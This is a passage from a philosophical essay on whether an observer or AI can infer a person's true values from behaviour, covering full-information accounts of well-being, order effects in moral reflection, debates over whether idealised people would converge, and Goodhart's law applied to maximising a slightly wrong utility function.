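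Their main reason is that the intended pair must contain a lot of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information. Another of their reasons is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied Allais's gambles, their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to separate values from mistakes, and nobody has found one.

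These reasons show that the intended pair is complicated, but Ruth's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain contains something like wants and something like a flawed way of acting on them, the shortest program for her behaviour might use the intended pair. The argument may also prove too much, since the same move works in physics. One could replace the usual laws and initial conditions with an empty beginning and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is useless to them.

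A defender of the conjecture can answer that the intended pair specifies both Ruth's behaviour and how far she falls short of her own aims in every situation. This extra information makes the program longer unless a short calculation can derive it from her behaviour alone, and nobody has found one. The conjecture is therefore plausible, though unproven. Even if it is false, the intended pair can be shorter than its exact opposite by only a couple of minus signs, which is an odd basis for deciding what someone values.

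### What a normative assumption adds

We therefore need normative assumptions to separate Ruth's values from her mistakes. One such assumption is that regret signals error, so if Ruth sincerely regrets an action, the alternative had a higher reward. This rules out the rational and indifferent pairs, in which eating the cake scores at least as high as leaving it, but not the anti-rational pair, in which eating it was worse. Ruling out that pair requires another assumption, such as that nobody always chooses what she wants least.

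But we could also reasonably assume that an informed, uncoerced choice shows what a person values, and that regret often expresses guilt she has picked up from other people. Ruth knew what was in the cake and nobody made her eat it, so on this assumption she wanted it. This assumption and the previous one both fit everything she does, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how to treat her.

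Armstrong describes a machine so simple that we can know its entire program. It presses one button repeatedly until an observer flips a switch, then presses a second button until the observer flips the switch back. Perhaps the machine values presses of the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it values presses of the second, and the switch frees it from annoying social obligations. Or perhaps it is rational throughout, and the switch changes which button gives it pleasure. One commenter argued that biology would settle the matter for a human, because if flipping the switch lowers her evolutionary fitness, it has damaged her, and there may be reason to prefer the first interpretation. But this is another normative assumption, and a doubtful one, because people's goals differ from evolution's.

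Some biases are hard to tell from tastes even when we have plenty of examples. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Someone may pay more for chocolate after thinking of a high number, and more again if the shop is playing music she likes. Most of us would call the effect of the number a bias and might call the effect of the music a preference for pleasant surroundings, but the pattern of behaviour is the same, since in both cases something other than the chocolate raises the price she will pay.

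### Could we look inside her head, or ask her?

Even if wants and plans are separate parts of the brain, a good scan might not tell us which is which. In another appendix to the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's program, we could tell which one she has by seeing whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to be sure that a variable named "chance of winning" really stood for that, and nothing in a brain is labelled. Even complete knowledge of the mechanism may not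 be enough, as the machine with the buttons shows.

Asking Ruth what she values doesn't settle the question, because speech is behaviour too. She has told us that she shouldn't have eaten the cake, but in the rational pair she says this because she likes saying it. That is a perverse thing to believe about Ruth, though we similarly don't take a dishonest politician's speeches as a guide to what he wants. Sammy Martin, in a comment on *Learning human preferences*, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Ruth's values are the same in both, any difference must come from bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions we need but, as Martin accepts, it can't remove them. Approval has biases of its own, and someone still has to say whether Ruth's eating or her disapproval is the biased response.

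Yet people constantly interpret each other's behaviour, and their interpretations often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that humans must share normative assumptions, since observation alone could not have produced this agreement. A program might be able to learn these assumptions from us. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, we label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The program can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, and learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, values, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate, and the program treats a psychology paper as just another thing that a human predictably wrote. It could try to copy the human ability to interpret others, but separating that ability from everything else in the brain is the same problem it started with.

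Language models can now discuss regret and temptation much as people do, which favours the optimistic scenario for everyday cases like Ruth's. They have less evidence to draw on where people disagree. For example, Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm, which seemed reason enough to reject the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. Armstrong agreed that any particular pair is easy to reject, but said that a great many others would remain, often simpler than the intended one. Another participant saw a problem with one natural constraint, that people be good at getting what they want. If our actions are making a terrible future more likely,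 for reasons we don't yet understand, the program would conclude that we want that future.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Some researchers have recently accepted that assumptions are needed and studied how much an observer can learn from each one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is still learning what is good for her, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. One possible assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, which means that the average amount by which her choices fall short of the best one shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing more. If she always picks thrillers, she may find every other genre worthless, or just as good as thrillers.

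An observer can learn much more by assuming that she is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses better options more often. The probability that she chooses an option is proportional to e^(β*R*), where *R* is her current estimate of its reward and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Her estimates approach the true rewards over time. Under this assumption, even her less common choices are informative. If she chooses thrillers 80 per cent of the time and comedies 20 per cent, the difference in reward is ln(80/20)/β, or about 1.39/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once we fix the sum of the rewards, the average error of an observer who uses this method will, with high probability, shrink towards zero.

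This is a strong result, but it isn't clear that the formula describes people. Suppose Ruth eats the cake at eight parties out of ten. The formula treats her mistakes as random, so it implies that she values eating the cake, but her mistakes all go in one direction. The formula also assumes that β is never negative, meaning that she is never more likely to choose the worse option. If temptation makes β negative whenever cake is near, the same eight slices show that she would rather not eat it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality, and leave better models to future work.

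Beliefs add a further unknown, since Ruth might have eaten the cake because she thought it was sugar-free. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers cases where several models of the world fit the same behaviour, and works out the range of things an agent might do in a new situation, given all the models that fit. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty when predicting what someone will do, but a renormalisation has to produce a single utility function.

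### The debate over "the human's utility function"

There may be no right pair to find. The commenter who gave the example of the kitchen knife also argued, under Armstrong's post, that no way of splitting a person into a planner and a reward function is true if nobody built her out of those parts. Some ways are more useful than others, but we need further assumptions to measure usefulness. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, holds a similar view, and one entry in his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* advises people to talk less about "the human's utility function". For him, a person is a cluster of atoms, and she has preferences only within a simplified model that somebody has made of those atoms. Once we have chosen a model and a method for reading values off it, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against.

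Physics determines what Ruth would do in any situation, so some function must describe it. But that function describes only her policy, which the observer knew from the start, so it need not be her utility function. For example, a function that gives smoking the highest score would perfectly predict a smoker who keeps failing to quit, but it would be no use to anyone who wanted to help her.

A better reply is that something can depend on a simplified description and still be a matter of fact. We can speak of temperature only when we describe a great many molecules together, yet a thermometer can be wrong. The comparison doesn't quite work, though, because physicists can test a description of a gas by its predictions, whereas the four descriptions of Ruth make the same predictions. Steiner suggests that we should try to model people as they want to be modelled, which would give Ruth some say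 in whether her eating or her regret counts as the mistake.

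## Would more information and longer reflection lead to one answer?

Perhaps Ruth could settle these questions herself if she knew enough and had long enough to think. Philosophers have developed this idea mostly in theories of well-being, or what is good for a person, called full-information accounts. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the many philosophers who have taken it up.

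The hope that informed reflection would always lead to the same values could mean several things. One person might reach the same values regardless of the order in which she learned things and thought about them. Different people might all come to agree. Or different procedures, such as solitary study and organised debate, might give the same result for the same person. Evidence for one of these claims isn't always evidence for the others.

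### What Brandt and Railton added

On the simplest theory, something is good for Ruth if she wants it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how philosophers moved from that theory to ones that require full information. The simplest theory fails if Ruth wants a strong drug and doesn't know its long-term effects. So we ask what she would want if she knew all about the drug and its effects. She may also need to know about the alternatives and be clever enough to understand what she is told. She may have to experience some things for herself, because a description of two films won't tell her how each would affect her. She must also be instrumentally rational, meaning that she wants suitable means to her ends.

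In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt added a psychological process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Ruth would repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Her desires are rational if they would survive this process. If she often pictured her brother lying awake over his debts, she might stop wanting his restaurant to fail, but she would probably still like canals.

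Brandt's test is causal. A desire passes if it would survive exposure to the facts, and the test is supposed to involve no value judgement. Loeb (1995) objects that such an approach can't capture the intuition that made information seem important, which is that informed desires are better. Information can change a desire without improving it. If Ruth pictured the bacteria spread by kissing vividly enough, she might never want to kiss anyone again, but it would be odd to conclude that kissing had never been good for her.

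Railton added a distinction between the fully informed person and the person whose good is in question. His example is Lonnie, who feels ill on a journey abroad and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, thinking about the actual Lonnie's situation, would want him to want clear liquids. On Railton's account, a person's good is what his informed self would want him to want.

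The extra step matters because an informed self may have desires that don't suit the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. It doesn't follow that the actual labourer should spend his time trying to prove them. Railton's informed self is an adviser, so he can set aside his own tastes and consider what would suit the labourer.

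But the adviser might not give good advice. Shemmer points out that he might want leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, which would show only a perverse wish to see the labourer suffer. We could require him to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for the labourer, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer also describes an informed self who converts to a religion and now wants his actual self to convert too, though the information permits this conversion without requiring it. If information can leave such a choice open, even a perfectly informed and rational adviser could have chosen either way.

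### Can an adviser know every life from the inside?

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to stay in the city or join a religious community that shuns modern life. If some experiences teach us things that no description can, her adviser has to live both lives. *Against utilitarianism*, by the blogger gwern, reconstructs the two ways the adviser might do this.

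In the serial version, she lives one life after the other and keeps her memories. But she can't experience the community as Ruth would, because Ruth would arrive there without the memory of a full life in the city. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all the memories at the end, so she knows what each life was like for the person living it. But she may have judged the community life better while she was living it and the city life better while she was living that one, so someone still has to decide how to combine these verdicts.

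Rosati raises a related difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995) explains in a review that someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't give anyone new tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character so completely that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), similarly says that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

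Sobel later defended idealisation against a different objection, that people who think desires create value have no reason to idealise them. He compared idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which she cleanses her palate between flavours and the tester varies their order. Ruth couldn't compare two lives this way, because she would have to forget the first life to experience the second without its influence, and then she couldn't compare them.

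Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Another thesis that gwern describes, by Anton Tupa, holds that the adviser could know what a life is like without adopting the outlook of the person living it. These replies seem plausible for many pairs of lives. A novelist can understand a monk and a banker well enough to write convincingly about both. But the novelist could understand both outlooks and still not know how much weight to give each.

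In a third thesis, Stephen Campbell proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and use a points system to settle ties and cycles. That would produce a ranking, but as we have already seen, the ranking would depend heavily on the points system.

According to gwern, the argument is wrong to require an adviser who never makes a mistake, because no moral theory could supply one. This is a good reply if the adviser's preference is evidence about what is good for Ruth, since fallible evidence can still be useful. It is less convincing if the adviser's informed preference is what makes something good for Ruth. In that case, if the adviser prefers the city after one sequence of lives and the community after another, we can't call either preference mistaken, because there is no further fact about what is good for Ruth that it could get wrong.

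A more modest reply is that we don't need to judge between every pair of lives. One commenter on gwern's post imagined Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We can clearly judge that Alice has the better day. Another commenter answered that we can also see that some computer programs will stop, although Turing proved that no method can tell us, for every program, whether it will. We can compare Alice with Bob despite Sobel's argument, but easy cases like theirs don't show that we can compare all lives.

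A third participant suggested that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. A theory of well-being can have such gaps, just as a definition of baldness can leave it undecided whether some people are bald. But this doesn't help with renormalisation, which can't leave gaps.

The trouble can arise with just two possible futures. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and if she stays single she will prefer being married. She already has all the relevant information, but each life would lead her to prefer the other, and it isn't clear which preference should decide.

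### How the order of learning could matter

Ruth might still reach one answer if the order of her reading and experiences made no difference to what she learned from them overall. Carlsmith doubts that this is so. Much of ordinary life depends on chance. Someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical job in Delaware, so he moves there with her, reads Seneca and befriends the libertarians she knows. If he had met someone else first, he might have come to care about other things. Carlsmith thinks idealised reflection could depend on chance in the same way, even if the person eventually reads every book and has every experience.

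A toy model shows how this could happen. Let a number between 0 and 1 measure how far Ruth leans towards the world of ten billion people rather than the world of a few million who live for a thousand years. Suppose she starts at 0.5. A book on population moves her halfway from wherever she is to 1, and a book on long life moves her halfway from wherever she is to 0. If she reads the book on population first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so she favours the smaller world. If she reads the book on long life first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she favours the larger one.

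Rereading the books doesn't help. If she keeps alternating between them, she ends up swinging between one third and two thirds, depending on which book she read last. This happens wherever she starts.

The order wouldn't matter if Ruth remembered both books perfectly and weighed them side by side, and we would expect an idealised reader to have a good memory. But it matters again if the first book changes what she finds persuasive. Suppose that she dismisses the book on long life whenever she is above 0.5, and the book on population whenever she is below it. Then the book she reads first determines which side of 0.5 she stays on, and each time she rereads it she moves closer to 0 or 1. So the question is whether an idealised person's standards for judging arguments would depend on what she had read.

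People's moral standards seem to depend on the order in which they consider cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), gave moral dilemmas in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. In one version this means pushing that person into the trolley's path, and in another it means flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards them. People who considered the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

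Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The philosophers' answers varied with the order in which they had seen the cases. In a study published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case, but this did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

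A short pause is very different from a thousand years of thought, so these experiments don't show that idealised reflection would depend on order. An idealised philosopher could also learn about the effect and try to correct for it. But the shift in principles is worrying, because people use principles to judge further cases. If a philosopher rejects double effect because she happened to consider the pushing case first, and then relies on that rejection for the rest of her career, more reflection could extend the influence of that order to her other views. And if training and familiarity were gradually removing order effects, we would expect the philosophers in these experiments to show smaller ones.

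Judgements about whole lives, which Sobel's adviser has to make, may be no steadier. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, conclude that when people say how satisfied they are with their lives, they form a judgement on the spot from whatever information comes to mind, rather than reporting a stable inner state. Their answers therefore depend strongly on context. An adviser who could keep a whole life in mind might avoid this problem. The finding is mainly a reason not to assume that Ruth already has a settled verdict on her life that more information would only make clearer.

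### Galaxy Joe

Even if every order of reflection led to the same answer, a person might not want to accept it. Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would need a brain the size of a galaxy, though people often speak of "full information" as if it meant reading more newspapers. He calls his own version of this being "galaxy Joe".

Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. Tiny machines like mirrors bounce light between them in enormously complicated patterns, computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz, but admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but Galaxy Joe gravely warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

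Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But in another of his examples, he would become a convinced egoist if he read a certain novel, even though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. As an altruist, he might think this a good reason not to read it. So he can't tell whether a change of values is an insight or a kind of brainwashing just by checking for factual mistakes. He also wonders whether a dog's owner should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog before deciding whether to have it put down. If that seems silly, we need to know why the human case is different.

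Rosati's other objection also rests on the gap between a person and her informed self. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that Ruth may not care what her informed self wants. In Norlin's comparison, an imaginary version of someone who hates chocolate is obsessed with it, but that gives her no reason to order a chocolate pie. The comparison is a little unfair, since the imaginary chocolate lover doesn't know anything that the chocolate hater doesn't. Galaxy Joe, by contrast, may have seen something precious, but Carlsmith can't check whether he has.

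We could limit the idealisation to keep the adviser recognisable. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about her options, so they wouldn't apply to an account on which the adviser knows only as much as Ruth is capable of knowing. That limit would also rule out galaxy Joe. But Ruth is capable of knowing different things after a good night's sleep, a degree in physics or brain surgery, so someone still has to choose a limit.

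The galaxy Joe example also shows why agreement among idealised selves might not be enough. Carlsmith imagines an idea so powerful that it captures every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. All the galaxy Joes would then agree, but we could describe this either as converging on his true values or as all being caught by the same idea.

### Would different people come to agree?

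Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives the best-known philosophical argument that different people would come to agree. Smith holds that we have a reason to do something if all fully rational people would want us to do it in our circumstances. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and their desires are as coherent and unified as possible. If Ruth wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger at the station, she could make her desires more unified by acquiring a general desire to help people in need. Smith expects that people who revised their desires this way would end up wanting the same things.

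One of Smith's reasons for expecting fully rational people to agree comes from how we argue. When Ruth and her brother argue about whether she has a reason to lend him money, they think they are disagreeing about a single question. If each were only reporting what their own idealised self would want, both could be right and they would have nothing to dispute. Smith also points to past arguments that have produced agreement, such as those over slavery, and says we can often blame the remaining disagreements on ignorance, prejudice or deference to authority. He accepts that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about.

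The argument from how we talk is weak, because people can share a false assumption. Unity doesn't seem to guarantee agreement either. Someone who cares about everyone's happiness and someone who cares only about her own can each have a perfectly unified set of desires. The appeal to history is more promising, but we need to know why people came to agree.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will reach the best possible future, notes that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom, and that many societies have moved towards liberal and democratic values. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. Forethought thinks it very likely that advanced AI will help people correct factual errors and obvious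 mistakes in reasoning, which should bring their views closer together.

But agreement can have causes other than good arguments. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with quite different ultimate goals can agree for now that they are worth pursuing. Pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because the countries that held them won wars. We naturally see the change as progress because we grew up with modern values.

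Forethought also argues that people have done so little moral reflection that their present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after much more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way they go. If they walk for a hundred miles, a difference of just one degree in direction will leave them nearly three kilometres apart.

The calculation assumes flat ground. If the walkers were in a valley and always went downhill, they could start far apart and meet at the bottom. So the comparison shows that people who agree now could diverge later, but not that they are likely to. To judge how likely that is, we need to know whether anything draws people's values together as they reflect.

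Professional philosophers have reflected more than most people. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 of them, about 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties and rules. About 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter, and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one. They agreed more about some practical questions, such as capital punishment, which around 75 per cent thought impermissible and 18 per cent permissible.

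This spread is some evidence against quick convergence among people who know the same arguments. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because a philosopher's career is short and the survey doesn't show where her views are heading. The labels also don't show how deep the disagreement goes. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of several rival theories coincide, as though their defenders were climbing the same mountain on different sides. The agreement on capital punishment is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems, since philosophers tend to have similar backgrounds and share political views for reasons that have little to do with philosophy.

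Deliberative polling offers more direct evidence, because it measures people's opinions before and after discussion. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts and politicians. James Fishkin and colleagues compared them with a control group that answered the same questions but did not attend. On the most divisive issues, Republicans and Democrats generally moved closer together. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

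That is a large change for four days, and the control group makes it hard to attribute to events in the news. It shows that discussion doesn't have to harden people's disagreements. But the questions were about policy, so some participants may have changed their beliefs about a policy's effects while keeping the same values. They also all had the same papers and the same rules for discussion. The study is therefore evidence that one procedure can bring different people's views closer together, but we can't infer that another procedure would have led them to the same views.

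### Competition for status

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, gives a reason why more moral reflection could move people's values further apart. He thinks that competition for status drives much of human morality. People compete to display some value, which their society may have picked up by accident. Each person gains status by going a little further than the others, and to them this feels like moral progress. His example is filial piety in China, which grew more demanding until people took as a moral model someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

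If Dai is right, giving such a society more time and intelligence might only make the competition more extreme. Two societies whose competitions began differently by accident would move apart. Dai applies the argument to his own circle, where people gain status by pointing out that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. He believes this happens to be the right kind of progress, but accepts that it must look as absurd to an outsider as any other status game. He also suggests that careful, sceptical philosophy may exist mainly in English-speaking countries, and only through a historical accident. If so, even agreement among philosophers may reflect what their profession rewards.

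One reply is that extreme morality comes from coercion, either of some people by others or of one part of a person by another. On this view, people who cut off their own flesh are suppressing strong desires not to, and reflecting without fear would let them consider those desires. Dai answered that people caught up in a moral competition often feel no conflict. His critic compared this to a dictator citing the cheering crowds at his parades as proof that the country is united.

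This is hard to settle from history, since suppressed conflict can look the same as no conflict. A reflection procedure could remove the audience, and so the reward for going further than others. But people reflecting alone would lose the criticism that corrects individual mistakes. CEV, for example, is defined by what people would want if they had grown up further together, and Dai's argument is a reason to care what they would be competing over as they did.

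### Do values merge at higher levels of abstraction?

A more optimistic idea is that people already agree if we describe their values abstractly enough. One person loves pizza and hates seafood, and another has the opposite tastes, yet both want people to have food they enjoy. Proponents suggest that at some very high level most people's values merge into one, such as human flourishing. They also argue that there are fewer abstract descriptions than concrete ones, just as there are fewer countries than people and fewer moods than arrangements of atoms in a brain. Many different concrete values therefore have to map onto the same abstract one.

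But the number of descriptions shrinks because we leave out details, and we have to put them back before anyone can act. Suppose we describe every possible world as either "good" or "bad". Almost everyone will then prefer a good world, including people who disagree completely about which worlds are good. The diners can both accept a world where everyone eats what they like, so the abstract description does point to a compromise. Their utility functions still differ, because each would give a higher number to a world without the other's favourite dish.

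Forethought similarly argues that people who share a moral theory still have questions to settle. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters". A broader theory has more of them, such as how to trade happiness against knowledge, or whether the thousandth good thing adds as much value as the first.

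Whether reflection would settle these parameters depends partly on whether there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are, Forethought thinks people are more likely to come to believe the same things, though the truth might be so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it. If there aren't, it sees little reason for people with different starting points to choose the same values for every parameter. Overall, it thinks such wide agreement is unlikely, but it is more hopeful about trade among people who still disagree.

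Forethought also doubts the popular middle position that humans would agree with each other after reflection but not with aliens or AIs. Human preferences are similar, but Forethought compares relying on that similarity to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. It thinks it more likely that either almost nobody would converge, or something about the world, such as the quality of good experiences, would lead a wide range of minds to agree.

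This seems too quick, because the answer depends on how much agreement we need. Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. If so, a small difference in values can lose most of what matters. People's shared nature might well be enough for them to agree that a world of flourishing people is much better than one full of helium, but it would not be enough to give them the same utility function.

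### Would different procedures agree about one person?

Even if Ruth's values don't depend on the order of her reading, she could still reflect in several ways. She might work alone, or a hundred copies of her might argue and vote. When a simple principle conflicted with a strong intuition, she might give up the intuition or change the principle. Philosophers call the result of adjusting intuitions and principles to each other a reflective equilibrium, but this doesn't settle how readily she should revise each. Forethought counts these choices as further free parameters, along with how far a person is willing to let reflection take her from her present values.

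The holiday calculations suggest that information alone won't make the procedures agree. The traveller had all the relevant facts, and where she went still depended on the method of normalisation. More facts might change the numbers, and with some numbers the methods would agree, but no fact about the holidays determines which method to use.

Longer reflection might do better, because an informed Ruth would have views about the methods too. This only helps if different ways of reaching those views lead to the same method, and here too a small accident could change the result. In 2008, a commenter named Marcello pointed out to Yudkowsky that a person's mood on first hearing an argument could influence which arguments she came to trust. Carlsmith similarly suspects that how someone chooses to reflect might depend on the weather or what he ate for breakfast.

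Procedures may agree much better when they extend people's information and reflection moderately than when they extend them very far. One participant in a later discussion of CEV guessed that its results would be fairly stable if we imagined people about twice as intelligent, with ten times as much information and ten times as long to think, but that with unlimited resources the results might not settle on any single answer. He compared this to a valley that looks smooth from far away but has many small hollows in its floor, so that walkers who start on different slopes all descend into the valley but stop in different hollows.

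This is only a guess, but it fits the evidence fairly well. Four days of discussion brought voters closer together, while people who have spent careers on moral theory remain divided. If it is right, Ruth could probably trust a modest idealisation to correct her beliefs about drugs, flats and her brother's debts. But her choice between the two worlds may depend on which stable set of views her reflection leads her to.

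## Why would some renormalisations be bad to maximise?

Two utility functions can rank the options people usually face in the same order and still be maximised by very different worlds. Suppose Ruth cares about friendship, *x*, and adventure, *y*. One renormalisation scores an outcome as *x* + 0.9*y*, another as √*x* + √*y*, and another as the product *xy*. She can have 50 units of friendship and 45 of adventure, 45 and 40, or 30 and 50. All three functions rank these packages in that order, so if Ruth only ever chose between packages like these, it would hardly matter which function she used.

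Now suppose she can divide a hundred units between the two goods however she likes. To maximise *x* + 0.9*y*, she should put everything into friendship, because each unit she moves there from adventure raises the score by 0.1. The other functions fall as she does so:

| Friendship / adventure | *x* + 0.9*y* | √*x* + √*y* | *xy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 95 | 14.14 | 2,500 |
| 60 / 40 | 96 | 14.07 | 2,400 |
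| 90 / 10 | 99 | 12.65 | 900 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10.00 | 0 |

The damage grows as she moves more units. Moving the first ten takes 100 points off the product, and moving the last ten takes off 900. But each unit she moves raises *x* + 0.9*y* by the same amount, so maximising it gives her as much reason to move the last unit as the first.

Her loss depends on how well one good can replace the other. If the right function were the plain sum, *x* + *y*, the goods would be interchangeable one for one, and she would lose nothing. Under the sum of square roots, extra friendship partly makes up for the lost adventure, and she scores 10 out of a possible 14.1. Under the product, no amount of friendship makes up for having no adventure, so she scores 0 out of a possible 2,500.

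These fractions can be misleading because a utility function has no fixed zero. Ten out of 14.1 is the lowest score Ruth can get if she uses all hundred units, even though it sounds fairly good.

### When a measure stops tracking a goal

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them to control something, a pattern now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the extremal form, a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases stops tracking it when someone selects for extreme values of the measure.

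In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes how this might apply to utility functions. A slightly wrong function may match the true one among the options people normally consider, but a powerful maximiser searches a far larger set, where the two no longer match. The highest possible score on the wrong function is then no evidence of true value, so we should expect the chosen option to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to most people.

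Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the match fails. With the two goods, for example, maximising *x* + 0.9*y* does no harm if the true function is the plain sum. If the true function is the product, the result is much worse than random, because Ruth's division scores 0 and a random one scores 1,667 on average.

We have a clearer reason to expect trouble when a function leaves a value out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every good uses up resources and a simplified function ignores some of the goods. Whoever maximises that function can always raise it by taking resources from an ignored good, so she drives every ignored good to its lowest possible level. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications stops spending time on making them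 original.

Even then, she may end up better off than she started. In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and each extra unit of either takes more resources than the last. The best achievable mix has about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each but a slight gain for someone who began with 2. The model shows that ignored goods will fall, but we also need to know how far they can fall and how much that matters.

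### Is value fragile?

In the 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had helped a friend without ever helping anyone. And a mind that valued discoveries but not experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

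Yudkowsky claims that several omissions would be this bad, not that every one would. He doesn't expect a mind with the wrong utility function to notice a mistake, because nothing would alert it in the way that failed predictions can alert a mind to a false belief. He also doesn't think intelligence guarantees boredom. Exploring is useful, but he argues that most maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, then keep repeating the best thing they had found.

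All these examples remove a value completely. According to Carlsmith, the researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that this is a rather specific way for values to differ slightly. Yudkowsky sometimes suggests that the point also applies to other small changes. If we had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, he would expect the value of the resulting world to fall rapidly.

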